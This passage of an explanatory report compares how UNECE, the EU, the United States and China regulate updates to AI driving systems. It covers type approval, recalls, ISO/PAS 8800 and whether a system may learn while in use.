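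In June 2024, the forum adopted guidance with a similar aim. According to UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), developers should validate AI systems before deploying them, and updates should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. "Significantly" leaves room for small changes. A bounded estimate of tyre grip might qualify as one, but it is harder to argue that for a new way of choosing when to overtake. The forum had changed the document's title from "resolution" to "guidance document" because the work was at an early stage.

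The 2026 rules don't appear to settle whether a driving system may learn in use. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) doesn't include learning in use in its list of the draft's main parts. The draft did apparently contain a statement on the use of AI, since CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025) was meant to clarify that statement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the experts' plan for the next phase includes "software parameter adaptation", thresholds for system updates, and driving systems that consist of a single AI model. The experts have until January 2029 to propose amendments. A developer who wants to use online updates before then should raise them with the approval authority early, rather than assume that the rules permit or ban them.

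Even offline retraining could become too frequent for authorities to approve each version. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, partly to avoid re-approving the model after every update. This would let safe corrections reach the road sooner. But a well-run process can still produce a bad model, and auditors need to know what good practice looks like. UNECE's *AI*, the proposal that led to the forum's expert group on AI, warned that approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing AI development. In mid-2026 the group had still not finished its reference document and asked for time until June 2027, according to UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026).

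Developers can fill some of this gap with ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles that the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. Under it, developers should plan how they will monitor the system after release, check whether field data still support the assumptions in their safety argument, and repeat the affected analysis and tests when they change the model. For example, the towed pickup disproves the assumption that vehicles always move in the direction they face. A developer whose safety argument relied on that assumption should look for other parts of the system that rely on it too. The specification is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it, and it doesn't set a number of test miles or an acceptable miss rate.

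### Approval in Europe, recalls in America and China's mixture

In a type-approval system such as the EU's, an authority examines the vehicle before sale and reviews any later update that affects the approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which tests how well a car drives itself. NHTSA doesn't approve updates in advance, but it can investigate defects and order recalls. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days. States can add their own controls, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways.

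In the United States, a company can install a correction before it files a recall report. In the towed pickup case, Waymo finished installing its correction across the fleet in January 2024 and filed the report in February. Under type approval, the authority might have had to examine the correction before Waymo installed it. If the fleet made a mistake ten times a day, each week of waiting would allow another 70 mistakes. But an outside check might catch a correction that doesn't work, such as Waymo's November 2026 update for closed lanes.

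The new global regulation doesn't remove this difference. According to NHTSA, each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the regulation, but can give written reasons if it decides that it can't. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may cover safety cases, continuous monitoring and improvements after deployment. Comments are due by 31 July 2027.

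China combines advance approval with recalls. Since August 2021, its industry ministry has required carmakers to get approval before using software updates to add or change automated driving functions. A February 2025 notice from the ministry and the market regulator requires companies to register over-the-air updates before release and forbids using updates to conceal defects, so a company can't avoid a recall by quietly correcting a dangerous model. GB 44496-2024, a national standard similar to Regulation 156, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

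China has also published a mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative at the UN said the national rules are based on the draft global regulation, with more detailed provisions. The rules on updates clearly cover a retrained model that a company sends to its fleet, but how they would treat a change that a car makes to its own model is less clear.
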